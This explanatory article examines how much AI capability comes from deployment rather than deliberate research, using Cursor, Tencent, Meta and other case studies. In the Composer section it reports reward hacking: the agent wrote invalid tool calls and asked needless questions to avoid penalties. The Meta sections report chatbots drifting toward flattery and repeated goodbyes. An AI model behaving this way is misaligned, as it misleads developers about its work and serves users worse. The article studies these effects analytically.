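# How much AI capability comes from deployment rather than deliberate research

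## What it means for capability to come from deployment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants improve through both deliberate research and deployment. Deliberate research is the planned work of developers who invent algorithms, pay for larger training runs, buy or build training data, and design experiments. Deployment is the use of a model for real work by customers or the developer's own staff. It gives the company records it can train on, reveals faults that testers had not thought of, and brings in money for more research. The balance between research and deployment matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress or tests a system before release, because any capability the system gains through use comes after those tests.

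No developer has published a figure for the share of progress in the most capable models that comes from use. Such a figure would only partly answer the question, because research and use make each other more valuable, and part of the gain therefore belongs to both. "How much" also has several meanings, and the same facts give a different percentage under each. Capability here means what a system can do at a stated cost and with stated tools, so a chatbot that users merely find friendlier has not become more capable.

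### How developers build a model, and what stays fixed during use

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. Training gives the model examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

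Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet adapted to a particular use. Developers adapt it through post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's attempts are scored and it becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The score can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

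In the fourth stage, developers wrap the model in other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. Engineers call the software that lets a model plan, call tools and act scaffolding. Developers then release the system, either to outside customers or only inside the company. In the stage after release, they monitor and update it, studying feedback and correcting what went wrong. For the next version, they can train the existing model further or pretrain a new one, and each set of weights they save during training is a checkpoint. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The role of post-training is relevant here because records of use are a natural material for it.

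Using a chatbot does not ordinarily change its weights, even if a user spends all day teaching it the quirks of a project. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. The closest things to an exception were memory features and the coding company Cursor, which updates one of its models several times a day. This had changed little by mid-2026. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes production assistants as overwhelmingly leaving weights frozen. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call current models "largely static" and give the main technical reason, which is that a network that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones (catastrophic forgetting).

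So in most cases a lesson from use has to pass through something outside the conversation, whether a log, a memory file, a public web page or a research budget, before it can improve anything.

### The definition and the four routes

A deployment gain is an improvement that would have come later, or not at all, if nobody had used the system. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that use.

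Because the definition includes capability that "would have come later" without deployment, an estimate of the deployment gain needs a date. Suppose customers complain in March that a model mangles spreadsheets, and the developer immediately fixes a fault that its own testers would have found in September. In April the whole fix counts as a deployment gain, but two years later deployment has contributed only a six-month head start. An estimate also needs an assumption about what the developer would have done instead. A company without user records could have spent more on paid data, and the more easily it could have done so, the smaller the deployment gain.

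Deployment can increase capability by four routes, the most direct of which is training on users' responses. When a user corrects an answer, the correction contains information about what the answer should have been. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the fact that a model often does better once it has read the user's follow-up message. It trains the model on that improved behaviour, with no separate human ratings. After training on real conversations from the WildChat collection, the model improved on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following, and its other abilities did not suffer. Better instruction-following is a gain in capability, but a better alignment score may partly reflect answers that people like more.

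Companies have data from deployment that they can use for training. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists four sources of training data: public information from the internet, datasets obtained under commercial agreements, data that users or crowd workers provide, and chats and coding sessions that users allow the company to use. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) reports that the company changed the default for that permission in 2025, so that users' inputs and outputs were available for training unless the user opted out. Previously, users had to opt in. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* applies a new five-year retention period to the feedback that users submit about answers. These documents establish what the company may collect and keep, but not how much better any model became as a result.

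Deployment can also add to capability more slowly, through the public internet. Someone writes a program or an article with a model's help, fixes the mistakes and publishes it. Months later, a developer collects that page with many others for pretraining. Nobody involved has to intend to improve a model. The user still contributes, because people tend to publish what worked and discard what didn't. But people rarely mark which sentences on a web page came from a model, so this contribution is hard to trace.

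Capability can also improve without any change to a model's weights, as when users connect the model to tools, give it a memory, or find a way of prompting it that the developer did not know. Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the broader term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from pretraining or standard post-training. These include gains from extra computation at the time of use, added tools and scaffolds, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. Only some of these are deployment gains. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Its improvement did not come from a change in the base model, but engineers planned and built it, so it belongs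 to deliberate research. If a customer happened to find an equally good arrangement in the course of her work, that would be a deployment gain. Goemans and colleagues add that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier, so the number of clever set-ups in use is a poor guide to how much capability is gained this way.

In the last route, deployment helps the developer's own researchers by showing them what to fix and by funding their work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. On those figures, customers were covering the running costs, including research, while most of the investors' money was unspent. Customers still can't be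 credited with everything the researchers achieved, because investors could have paid instead, at least for a while, although they presumably invested because they expected customers. Without sales, the company would have to shrink its plans, since it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, far more than it has in the bank. An estimate of deployment gains should state whether it counts this funding, because the funding can outweigh the other routes.

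### Three levels of continual learning

The routes describe how use leads to improvement, but what is learned can also be kept in different places. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort continual learning, which is learning that continues after release, into three levels, depending on whether it changes the session, an external store, or the weights.

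In-context learning lasts only for one session. If a user tells a chatbot that her company writes dates with the day first, the chatbot does so for the rest of that conversation but not in later ones. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the same problem, which is that a model can work out from feedback how to improve its last answer but loses the improvement once the feedback is no longer in its context.

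In storage-based learning, the system saves lessons where it can look them up later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a frozen model an external memory that turned each completed task into short, plain-language rules, using either a verdict of success or failure or a correction given afterwards. Success rates rose as the memory filled but stayed flat for the same model without it. The pattern held for both Mistral Large, an open-weights model, and Claude Sonnet 5. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which has an obvious interest in the result, though the same model without the memory is the right baseline.

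Parameter-based learning changes a model's weights after release. The training on WildChat conversations is an example, since it put the lesson into the model and needed no stored note. Lessons may also last better in the weights. When a context window fills up, coding assistants commonly summarise it, and later summarise the summary. In the experiments of *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of such compression, compared with 80.4% when the researchers trained it into the weights.

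The level also affects who benefits. A rule in one firm's memory store helps that firm, while the same rule trained into a shared model helps every customer if it is true for all of them, which a convention about dates is not. Sales revenue and fault reports to researchers fall outside the three levels, because in those cases the people at the company learn rather than the system. Showing that no released system changes its own weights would therefore establish very little about the total size of deployment gains.

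### Three meanings of "how much"

Someone who asks how much capability comes from deployment may want to know how much would be lost without it. A government considering a ban on training on customers' data needs to know this removal loss. A historian of the field may instead want to divide the past five years' progress between research and deployment, with shares that add to 100%. A company deciding whether to offer a free version needs to know the marginal return, which is how much capability one more unit of use would bring.

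The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model's score on a test rises by 20 points in a year. Suppose also that research without use would have added 10 points, use without research would have added 2, and with neither, the score would not have changed. The separate effects total 12 points, so the other 8 came from research and use occurring together. Perhaps users exposed faults that researchers knew how to fix.

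Removing deployment reduces the gain from 20 points to 10, a loss of 50%. Removing research reduces it from 20 to 2, a loss of 90%. The losses add to 140% because the 8 points that require both inputs are lost when either input is removed, so they are counted twice.

To get shares that add to 100%, one has to divide the joint points between deployment and research. The usual method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages what each input contributes over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Deployment contributes 2 points if it is added first and 20 − 10 = 10 if it is added after research, so its average is 6 points, or 30% of the gain. For research the figures are 10 and 20 − 2 = 18, which average to 14 points, or 70%.

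| Method | Deployment | Research | Sum | Times the 8 joint points count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input on its own | 10% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Loss when one input goes | 50% | 90% | 140% | 2 |
| Average over both orders | 30% | 70% | 100% | 1 |

A writer could report 10% to make deployment look unimportant, or 50% to make it look important, without misstating a fact.

The Shapley value also depends on an arbitrary choice, the list of inputs, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Suppose research is split into algorithms and computing power, and neither achieves anything without the other. The three inputs can then be added in six orders. Deployment comes first in two of them and contributes 2 points. It comes second in two and again contributes 2, because only half of research is in place. It comes last in two and contributes 10. The average is 28 / 6, or about 4.7 points, so listing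 research as two inputs instead of one lowers deployment's share from 30% to 23%, although nothing about the model or its users has changed.

These figures compare all of the use with none of it, so they don't measure the marginal return at the present level of use, which is what a forecaster needs. If, with research in place, the first half of the year's use supplied 9 of the 10 points and the second half supplied 1, removing deployment would still eliminate 50% of the gain, but another six months of the same kind of use might add almost nothing. Conversely, deployment may have contributed little so far because there has been little use, while each further amount still adds as much as the last.

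The share of AI progress attributed to computing power rather than algorithms also depends on what is being explained. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computing power used in training explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but 88% of the score of the best model in the last part of the period. Growth in computing power alone could account for the entire rise in scores at the frontier. The regression has no term for deployment, so any contribution from deployment is included in the other terms.

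The Shapley value is already standard in this work. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) defines it as the average expected marginal contribution, and attributes between 25% and 70% of most improvements in image recognition to better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) turns to it for a reason that applies equally to deployment: in a nonlinear model, nobody can read the shares off the coefficients. There the method gave computing power 60–95% of the gains and algorithms 5–40%. Much of that spread depends on which two models one compares. Between a 2012 network and one from 2016, better efficiency accounted for about 41% of the improvement, and between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3 for about 7%. (The transformer is the design on which nearly all current language models rest.)

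There is also good evidence that such inputs depend on each other in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the measured benefit of an algorithm depends heavily on how much computing power is used. It extrapolates that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. Anyone who had tested them only on small models would have underestimated the contribution of algorithms, much as someone who measured deployment without research would find only 2 points in the example above.

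### Hard cases

A definition earns its keep on the awkward cases, and AI development has plenty of them.

User logs might show that a coding assistant keeps failing when customers move data from one kind of database to another. Engineers then use the logs to build a simulated version of the task, with an automatic check on the result, and train the next model on it by RL. The improvement counts as a deployment gain if, without the logs, the team would have built the task later or not at all. It would also vanish without the engineers' work, so it belongs among the joint points that a removal test counts twice. Assigning it to only one source is a matter of convention. A workable convention is to assign it to deployment when the logs determined what the task contained, and to research when they only confirmed a plan the team already had.

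A paid expert's demonstration is deliberate research under these definitions, even though it too involves a person showing the model how to do something. If a company hires a tax accountant to write example answers, the accountant is producing training data to order, and the work would not exist without the plan to train on it. Outsiders may still be unable to apply this distinction, because Anthropic, for one, puts data from users and data from crowd workers under a single item in its list of sources. The distinction is also less clear if the company pays accountants to do their ordinary work with the model and keeps a recording. The tax returns needed doing anyway, which is a reason to call this deployment, but the payment is a reason to call it bought data, so classifying it as deployment is a convention.

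In an A/B test, a developer randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. This is research because it is a designed experiment, and deployment because it runs on people doing real work. The definition can handle this overlap because it depends only on what would have happened without the use. Suppose version B completes 3 percentage points more of users' tasks than version A, and that without the test the team would have chosen by coin toss. The team would have picked B half the time, so the test adds 1.5 points on average. The other 1.5 points, and all the work of making version B, came from elsewhere. But if the developer chose B because people kept chatting for longer, B may be no more capable than A, in which case there is no capability gain to attribute.

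The hardest case to classify is a developer's engineers using its own model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that before release the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This counts as deployment because the models were doing real work, even though no customer had used them yet. Outsiders can see almost none of this kind of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies systems that companies use only internally as an area where public knowledge is especially limited.

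If the engineer's job is to improve the next model, the same hour of work is both use of the current model and research on its successor. Developers already assess separately how much their models speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, includes a judgement of this effect on the company's own research. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

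Under the definition, any progress that would have come later without the model's help is a deployment gain. Once models write most of a laboratory's code, nearly all of its research depends on using them, so the removal loss from deployment approaches 100% even if the company learns nothing from its customers. The remedy is to count staff use of the model as deployment but report it separately from customer use. A ban on training on customer data would not change the figure for staff use, and a company that lost all its customers could keep using its model in the laboratory as long as it could afford to run it.

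## Training models on how users respond

The coding company Cursor has described step by step how it trains models on what its users do. Its code editor includes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it. She accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab runs whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion shown produces feedback without anyone having to ask for it, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

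Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day and uses the responses to each one to train the next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Most language model developers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work, and release a new version every few months.

### Cursor Tab: when to suggest and when to show nothing

Suggestions that a programmer rejects distract her. Sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information to predict what she will do next, so even a better model should sometimes show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, used a separate filter to score suggestions on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted Tab itself to decide when to show a suggestion, so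 they trained it with RL.

In the simplified version that they published, Tab earns a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when she rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If she would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero only when p, the chance of acceptance, is greater than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, which is better than showing nothing, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training therefore pushes Tab to suggest when acceptance is more than 25% likely, although Tab never has to output a probability. Engineers can move the threshold by changing the rewards. For example, 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one would put it at 10%. Cursor's real reward also depends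 on the size of the suggestion and the opportunity to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there.

To turn rewards into better weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the model's weights determine it. Tab acts with some randomness, so that the engineers can see which actions earn high rewards. The direction in which to change the weights θ is then the average of

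R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab did, R is the reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

The formula holds only if the actions come from the same version of the model that the engineers are training, so the records they already have no longer qualify after a single update. If the previous version almost never offered to rename a variable, for example, its logs contain little evidence of how users respond to such offers, which the new version may make often. To get on-policy data, the engineers have to release the new checkpoint to users and record their responses. The training method therefore requires frequent releases, whether or not the engineers want to give users the latest model. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took them 1.5 to 2 hours.

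The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on equal traffic, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.011). The gain therefore comes mostly from showing fewer suggestions that users would reject. For example, if users previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

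A filter that only hides suggestions cannot raise the number that users accept, so the 1% rise might mean that some suggestions also got better. But the two published figures are rounded, so the true rise could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%, and users may also find shorter suggestions easier to accept. The improvement still counts as a gain from deployment against almost any baseline, because paid labellers cannot tell Cursor what a programmer in the middle of her own project would have accepted.

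### Composer: rewarding a coding agent

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands in response to written requests. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. These reproduce the computer well, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) presents training on live use as a way to remove the mismatch between simulation and real use.

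In each cycle, Cursor's engineers collect billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. They convert the users' responses into rewards, update the weights, and run the new checkpoint through a set of tests that includes the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. If the new checkpoint is not significantly worse at anything, they release it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints in a day. The rewards are noisy even when the data is on-policy (generated by the same checkpoint that is being trained), and the engineers need large batches to see any progress.

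In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and they waited 10.3% less time for a response. The first figure is the closest to a measure of ability, since programmers tend to keep code that works. The tests show that Composer improved, but Cursor has not published a comparison with a model that received the same amount of extra training in simulation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the company could have achieved without its users.

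Composer also found two ways to hack the reward. In one, it learned to write invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, on tasks that it was likely to fail. The engineers had at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided the negative reward it would have received for a genuine attempt that failed. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

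The other hack looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question and writing no code. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function Composer could always gain by asking more questions. The share of responses containing edits dropped until the engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the function.

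Both hacks relied on an outcome that scored zero. Tab also scores zero when it shows nothing, but the engineers had chosen the threshold below which showing nothing is the better option. With Composer, they had accidentally created options that carried no penalty.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but a user who needs working code will complain, which helps the engineers repair the reward. This argument holds for failures that users notice, but an edit that leaves a security hole nobody finds for months still counts as a success.

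### Learning from corrections

When a programmer rejects a suggestion, the model's developer learns that the model was wrong, but not what the right answer was. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recover the right answer from the code the programmer writes next. They tested their system in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant used by programmers at the Chinese technology company Tencent.

When CodeBuddy receives a request, Echo records the code just before and after the cursor. As long as both stretches remain in the file and the cursor stays between them, Echo treats the programmer as still filling the gap. Once she moves to another file or changes either stretch, Echo treats whatever is in the gap as her final code, whether she accepted, edited or ignored the original suggestion.

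The final code is often much longer than any sensible suggestion. A second language model trims it to what the programmer needed when she made the request, and keeps it short enough for her to check in seconds. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords, and examples where it is unclear whether the gap needed any code. The engineers also adjust the mix of examples, for instance by using fewer trivial ones, such as closing brackets, and more of medium length. They then train the model to produce the trimmed code directly.

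Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, the rate was 25.01% for a model trained on static data and 37.55% for the Echo model.

Dong and colleagues credit the five-month rise to engineers' continued improvements to the extraction, the trimming, the quality checks and the data mixture. A growing supply of user data does not explain it, because the main training set stayed fixed at 50,000 examples. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.73 million a day, so the training set was equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. The figures still reflect both use and research, because the engineers needed users' corrections to extract examples from, and the raw logs were too noisy to be of much use without that work.

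Tencent could perhaps have paid programmers to produce the examples instead. If each took ten minutes, 50,000 would take about 8,300 hours, which a large company could afford. Dong and colleagues would reply that work logs contain knowledge that programmers never publish, such as a business's internal rules. They suggest that such data could one day contribute more than pretraining, which is one position in a wider dispute about learning on the job. But the model improved just as much on code from other organisations, so most of what it learned cannot have been specific to Tencent. This counts somewhat against the claim that the data was irreplaceable.

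More data might still have helped. In a separate test on Python code, Dong and colleagues increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The model's output came to resemble the reference code more closely, with some outliers and no sign of levelling off. They measured this offline by text overlap, which is a weaker test than checking whether the code works.

The share of all code that came from the model rose much less than the acceptance rate. At Tencent Cloud, it went from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative increase of 9%, compared with 39% for the acceptance rate. For external users, the relative increases were 13% and 50%. As with Tab, a large part of the improvement seems to come from suggestions that are better timed or easier to accept.

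People who use a chatbot seldom write out the answer they wanted, so *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* relies on their follow-up messages instead. The model scores its own answer twice, with and without knowledge of the follow-up. For each token of the answer, the signal is

A = log [ π(token | conversation, follow-up) / π(token | conversation) ]

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose a user asks for a formal email, gets one that begins "Hey", and complains about the tone. If "Hey" had a probability of 0.40 before the complaint and 0.05 after it, A is log(0.125), or about −2.1, and training makes the word less likely in such emails. If "Dear" rises from 0.2 to 0.4, it gets a positive signal of about 0.7 wherever it occurs in an answer. When the follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal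 and A is close to zero, so the model hardly changes. Researchers call this self-distillation, because the model's behaviour with hindsight serves as the teacher for its behaviour without it.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 user follow-ups. The conversations came from a selection of WildChat that favours chats with corrections and complaints. They also trained one of the models on the same number of randomly chosen chats. The table shows scores before and after training.

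| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
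| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The largest gain, 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B, was on a test of which answers a judge prefers. The same model's maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8, an exception to the general pattern that other abilities do not suffer. Qwen3-8B improved at maths and coding when trained on the selected chats but got slightly worse when trained on random ones. The researchers suspect that smaller models are worse at interpreting what a user's follow-up implies about their answer.

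One control experiment shows that the useful information came from the users. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so Qwen3-4B might have been copying them. But when the researchers trained it to imitate those answers without using the users' reactions, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2.

### Learning from hearts and thumbs

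People chatting for company may reward a model for quite different things than programmers, who have a reason to want correct code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers first trained a smaller model to predict whether a message would get a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

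An A/B test compared three versions, with at least a million prompts each. The baseline gave no weight to predicted love reactions, while the moderate and aggressive versions gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Love reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. Because these reactions are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

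Training mostly changed the chatbot's personality. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the reward model learned this pattern. In the aggressive version, 2.8% of responses contained the word "bye", up from 0.72% in the baseline, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so there was little reason to expect training on it to make the chatbot more accurate.

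A later Meta project relied less on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much they used them when they did.

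Conversations with users supplied many of the situations that Meta trained on, but the main reward came from paid, trained annotators who compared possible responses. Nie and colleagues had tried to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue the conversation, but judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. They also gave a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, when flattery is common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They used the predictions only to help choose good training examples.

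Even the annotators' preferences could be misleading. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth with real users fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model overrated. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

The characters also became better at following their instructions, but mostly before the launch. The rate of violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7, the last before the launch, and to 5.8% in version 8. Meta's staff and hired testers supplied most of the feedback in that period, so most of this gain came from deliberate research. But version 7 scored lower than the Llama model on which Meta built it, by 50.5% to 68.0% on a difficult mathematics test and by 66.6% to 86.0% on a coding test.

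### What frequent updating adds

Some companies have isolated one part of the loop by testing what happens when they update a model more often or on more recent data. Xiaobu, the assistant on phones made by OPPO, shows a few suggested questions when a user opens it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, improved the language model that writes them in four steps, and used a separate A/B test to compare each step with the one before:

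| Step | Relative rise in click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Add the user's city and interests to the model's input | 11.6% |
| Give less weight to feedback from very active users | 5.7% |
| Weight feedback by the score of a ranking model | 19.6% |
| Update daily on a moving window of recent interactions | 20.1% |

The four gains compound to about 69%, which agrees with a direct comparison of the first and last versions, where the click-through rate rose from 0.95% to 1.61%. Daily updating supplied about 35% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that successive percentage gains add up.

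That is not the share due to deployment, because the baseline had already learned from users' clicks. The last step, daily updates, measures the value of fresh data compared with older data. Two of the engineered steps also work by making better use of clicks and would not help without them. Because Shi and colleagues added daily updates last, the test does not show how much the updates would have helped alone.

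Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *AIGQ*, ran a similar test on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where a model suggests searches on the homepage. A second model, updated daily on the latest clicks, predicts how likely users are to click on a suggestion, and this prediction is part of the first model's reward. In a ten-day A/B test, daily RL updates improved the click-through rate and a page-view measure. Xu and colleagues call the improvement consistent but don't quantify it in their discussion.

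A general model lacks much of this knowledge. On a test built from Taobao's logs, GPT-5.1 without any special training scored 0.34 for suggesting the right product category, while the paper's best model scored 0.47. For suggesting the exact search, the scores were 0.002 and 0.075. GPT-5.1 was moderately good at predicting the kind of product a shopper might want, but it lacked information about how Taobao shoppers phrase their searches and what they were searching for that month.

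At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on recent prompts from users of the latest model and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% greater engagement depth and 1.6% greater breadth. Their reward models also became outdated within weeks. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to mid-November 2024 correctly predicted 61.9% of a late-December batch, compared with 50% for guessing. A version also trained on December data predicted 74.2% correctly.

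Some of the gain from training on fresh data comes from keeping the model current. If users' interests change every month, a model that is updated to match them will always beat a copy that isn't, but it may be no more capable at the end of the year than at the start. A 20% advantage from daily updates does not mean that the model improves by 20% a day, or that the advantage will grow.

*SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026), the longest of these tests, studied a model that ranks potential car buyers so sales staff know whom to call first. For 160 days, half of 280 salespeople in two Chinese provinces worked from a frozen model, and the other half from a copy that Zhang updated every month on actual sales. The second group made 4.7% more sales in one province and 8.7% more in the other. In the province with the smaller gain, the updated model trailed for about 70 days before it moved ahead.

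Zhang argues that the advantage compounds as the model learns from its own deployment. The evidence is mixed. Once the gap in total sales had opened, it grew roughly in a straight line, which is consistent with a constant daily advantage. A compounding advantage would make the gap grow faster over time. The monthly figures tend to be higher towards the end, but they vary a lot. In the offline tests, the model scored the same after four rounds of updating as after one.

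In the same tests, 6.37% of the 10,000 people the original model ranked highest went on to buy. Four rounds of training on outcomes from deployment, with a conventional objective, raised this to only 6.61%. The full system reached 7.56% with a new objective that gives more credit when people the model had ranked near the top buy quickly. The new data alone therefore supplied about a fifth of the gain. The rest required Zhang's objective, which depends on records of rankings and sales that exist only because the company used the model.

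### New ability or better fit

A model can please its users more by gaining a new ability or by using an existing one in a way they prefer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes a way to tell these apart. It breaks a user's feedback into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully correct answer would have to satisfy it, and a "Spec", or optional refinement, if only some correct answers would. If a user asks for a short explanation of a scientific idea, for example, correcting a factual error or complaining that the answer is too long is a Fix, while asking for a kitchen analogy is a Spec. The method ignores a request for an unrelated poem because it isn't feedback on the answer.

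The method uses Fixes to change the model's default behaviour and trains a second component to suggest optional refinements only where they seem to apply. Without this separation, one person's liking for kitchen analogies could show up in everyone's answers. By the same test, learning to satisfy a Fix makes the model more capable, while learning to anticipate a Spec makes it fit users' wishes better.

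Live results are hard to sort in this way because users change their behaviour to suit the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that one model can do better in an A/B test while the other does better on a fixed set of prompts. In the A/B test, people learn to prompt each model differently, so the two models no longer face the same tasks. A rise in acceptance may therefore be partly due to users' learning. Fixed tests avoid this problem, but they leave out the private code and unusual requests that made live data attractive.

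| System | Main evidence | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, Qwen3-8B | Small gains on fixed tests of instructions, maths and coding | New ability |
| SalesLoop | More sales than with a frozen model | New ability at one narrow task, partly upkeep |
| Composer | More edits stay in the code | Probably some new ability |
| Echo | Acceptance rises far more than the model's share of the code | Some new ability, more fit |
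| Cursor Tab | Accepted suggestions rise by about 1% | Fit, mainly better timing |
| InitGen and AIGQ | More clicks with daily updates | Fit to current interests |
| CharacterFlywheel after launch | More engagement | Fit |
| Love reactions | More hearts, lower helpfulness | Fit, at some cost in ability |

Better timing could count as either capability or fit. A programmer might say that a good assistant should recognize when not to make a suggestion, and predicting what she will accept takes real skill. But Tab completes hardly any more of her work than before, so most of its improvement counts as fit.

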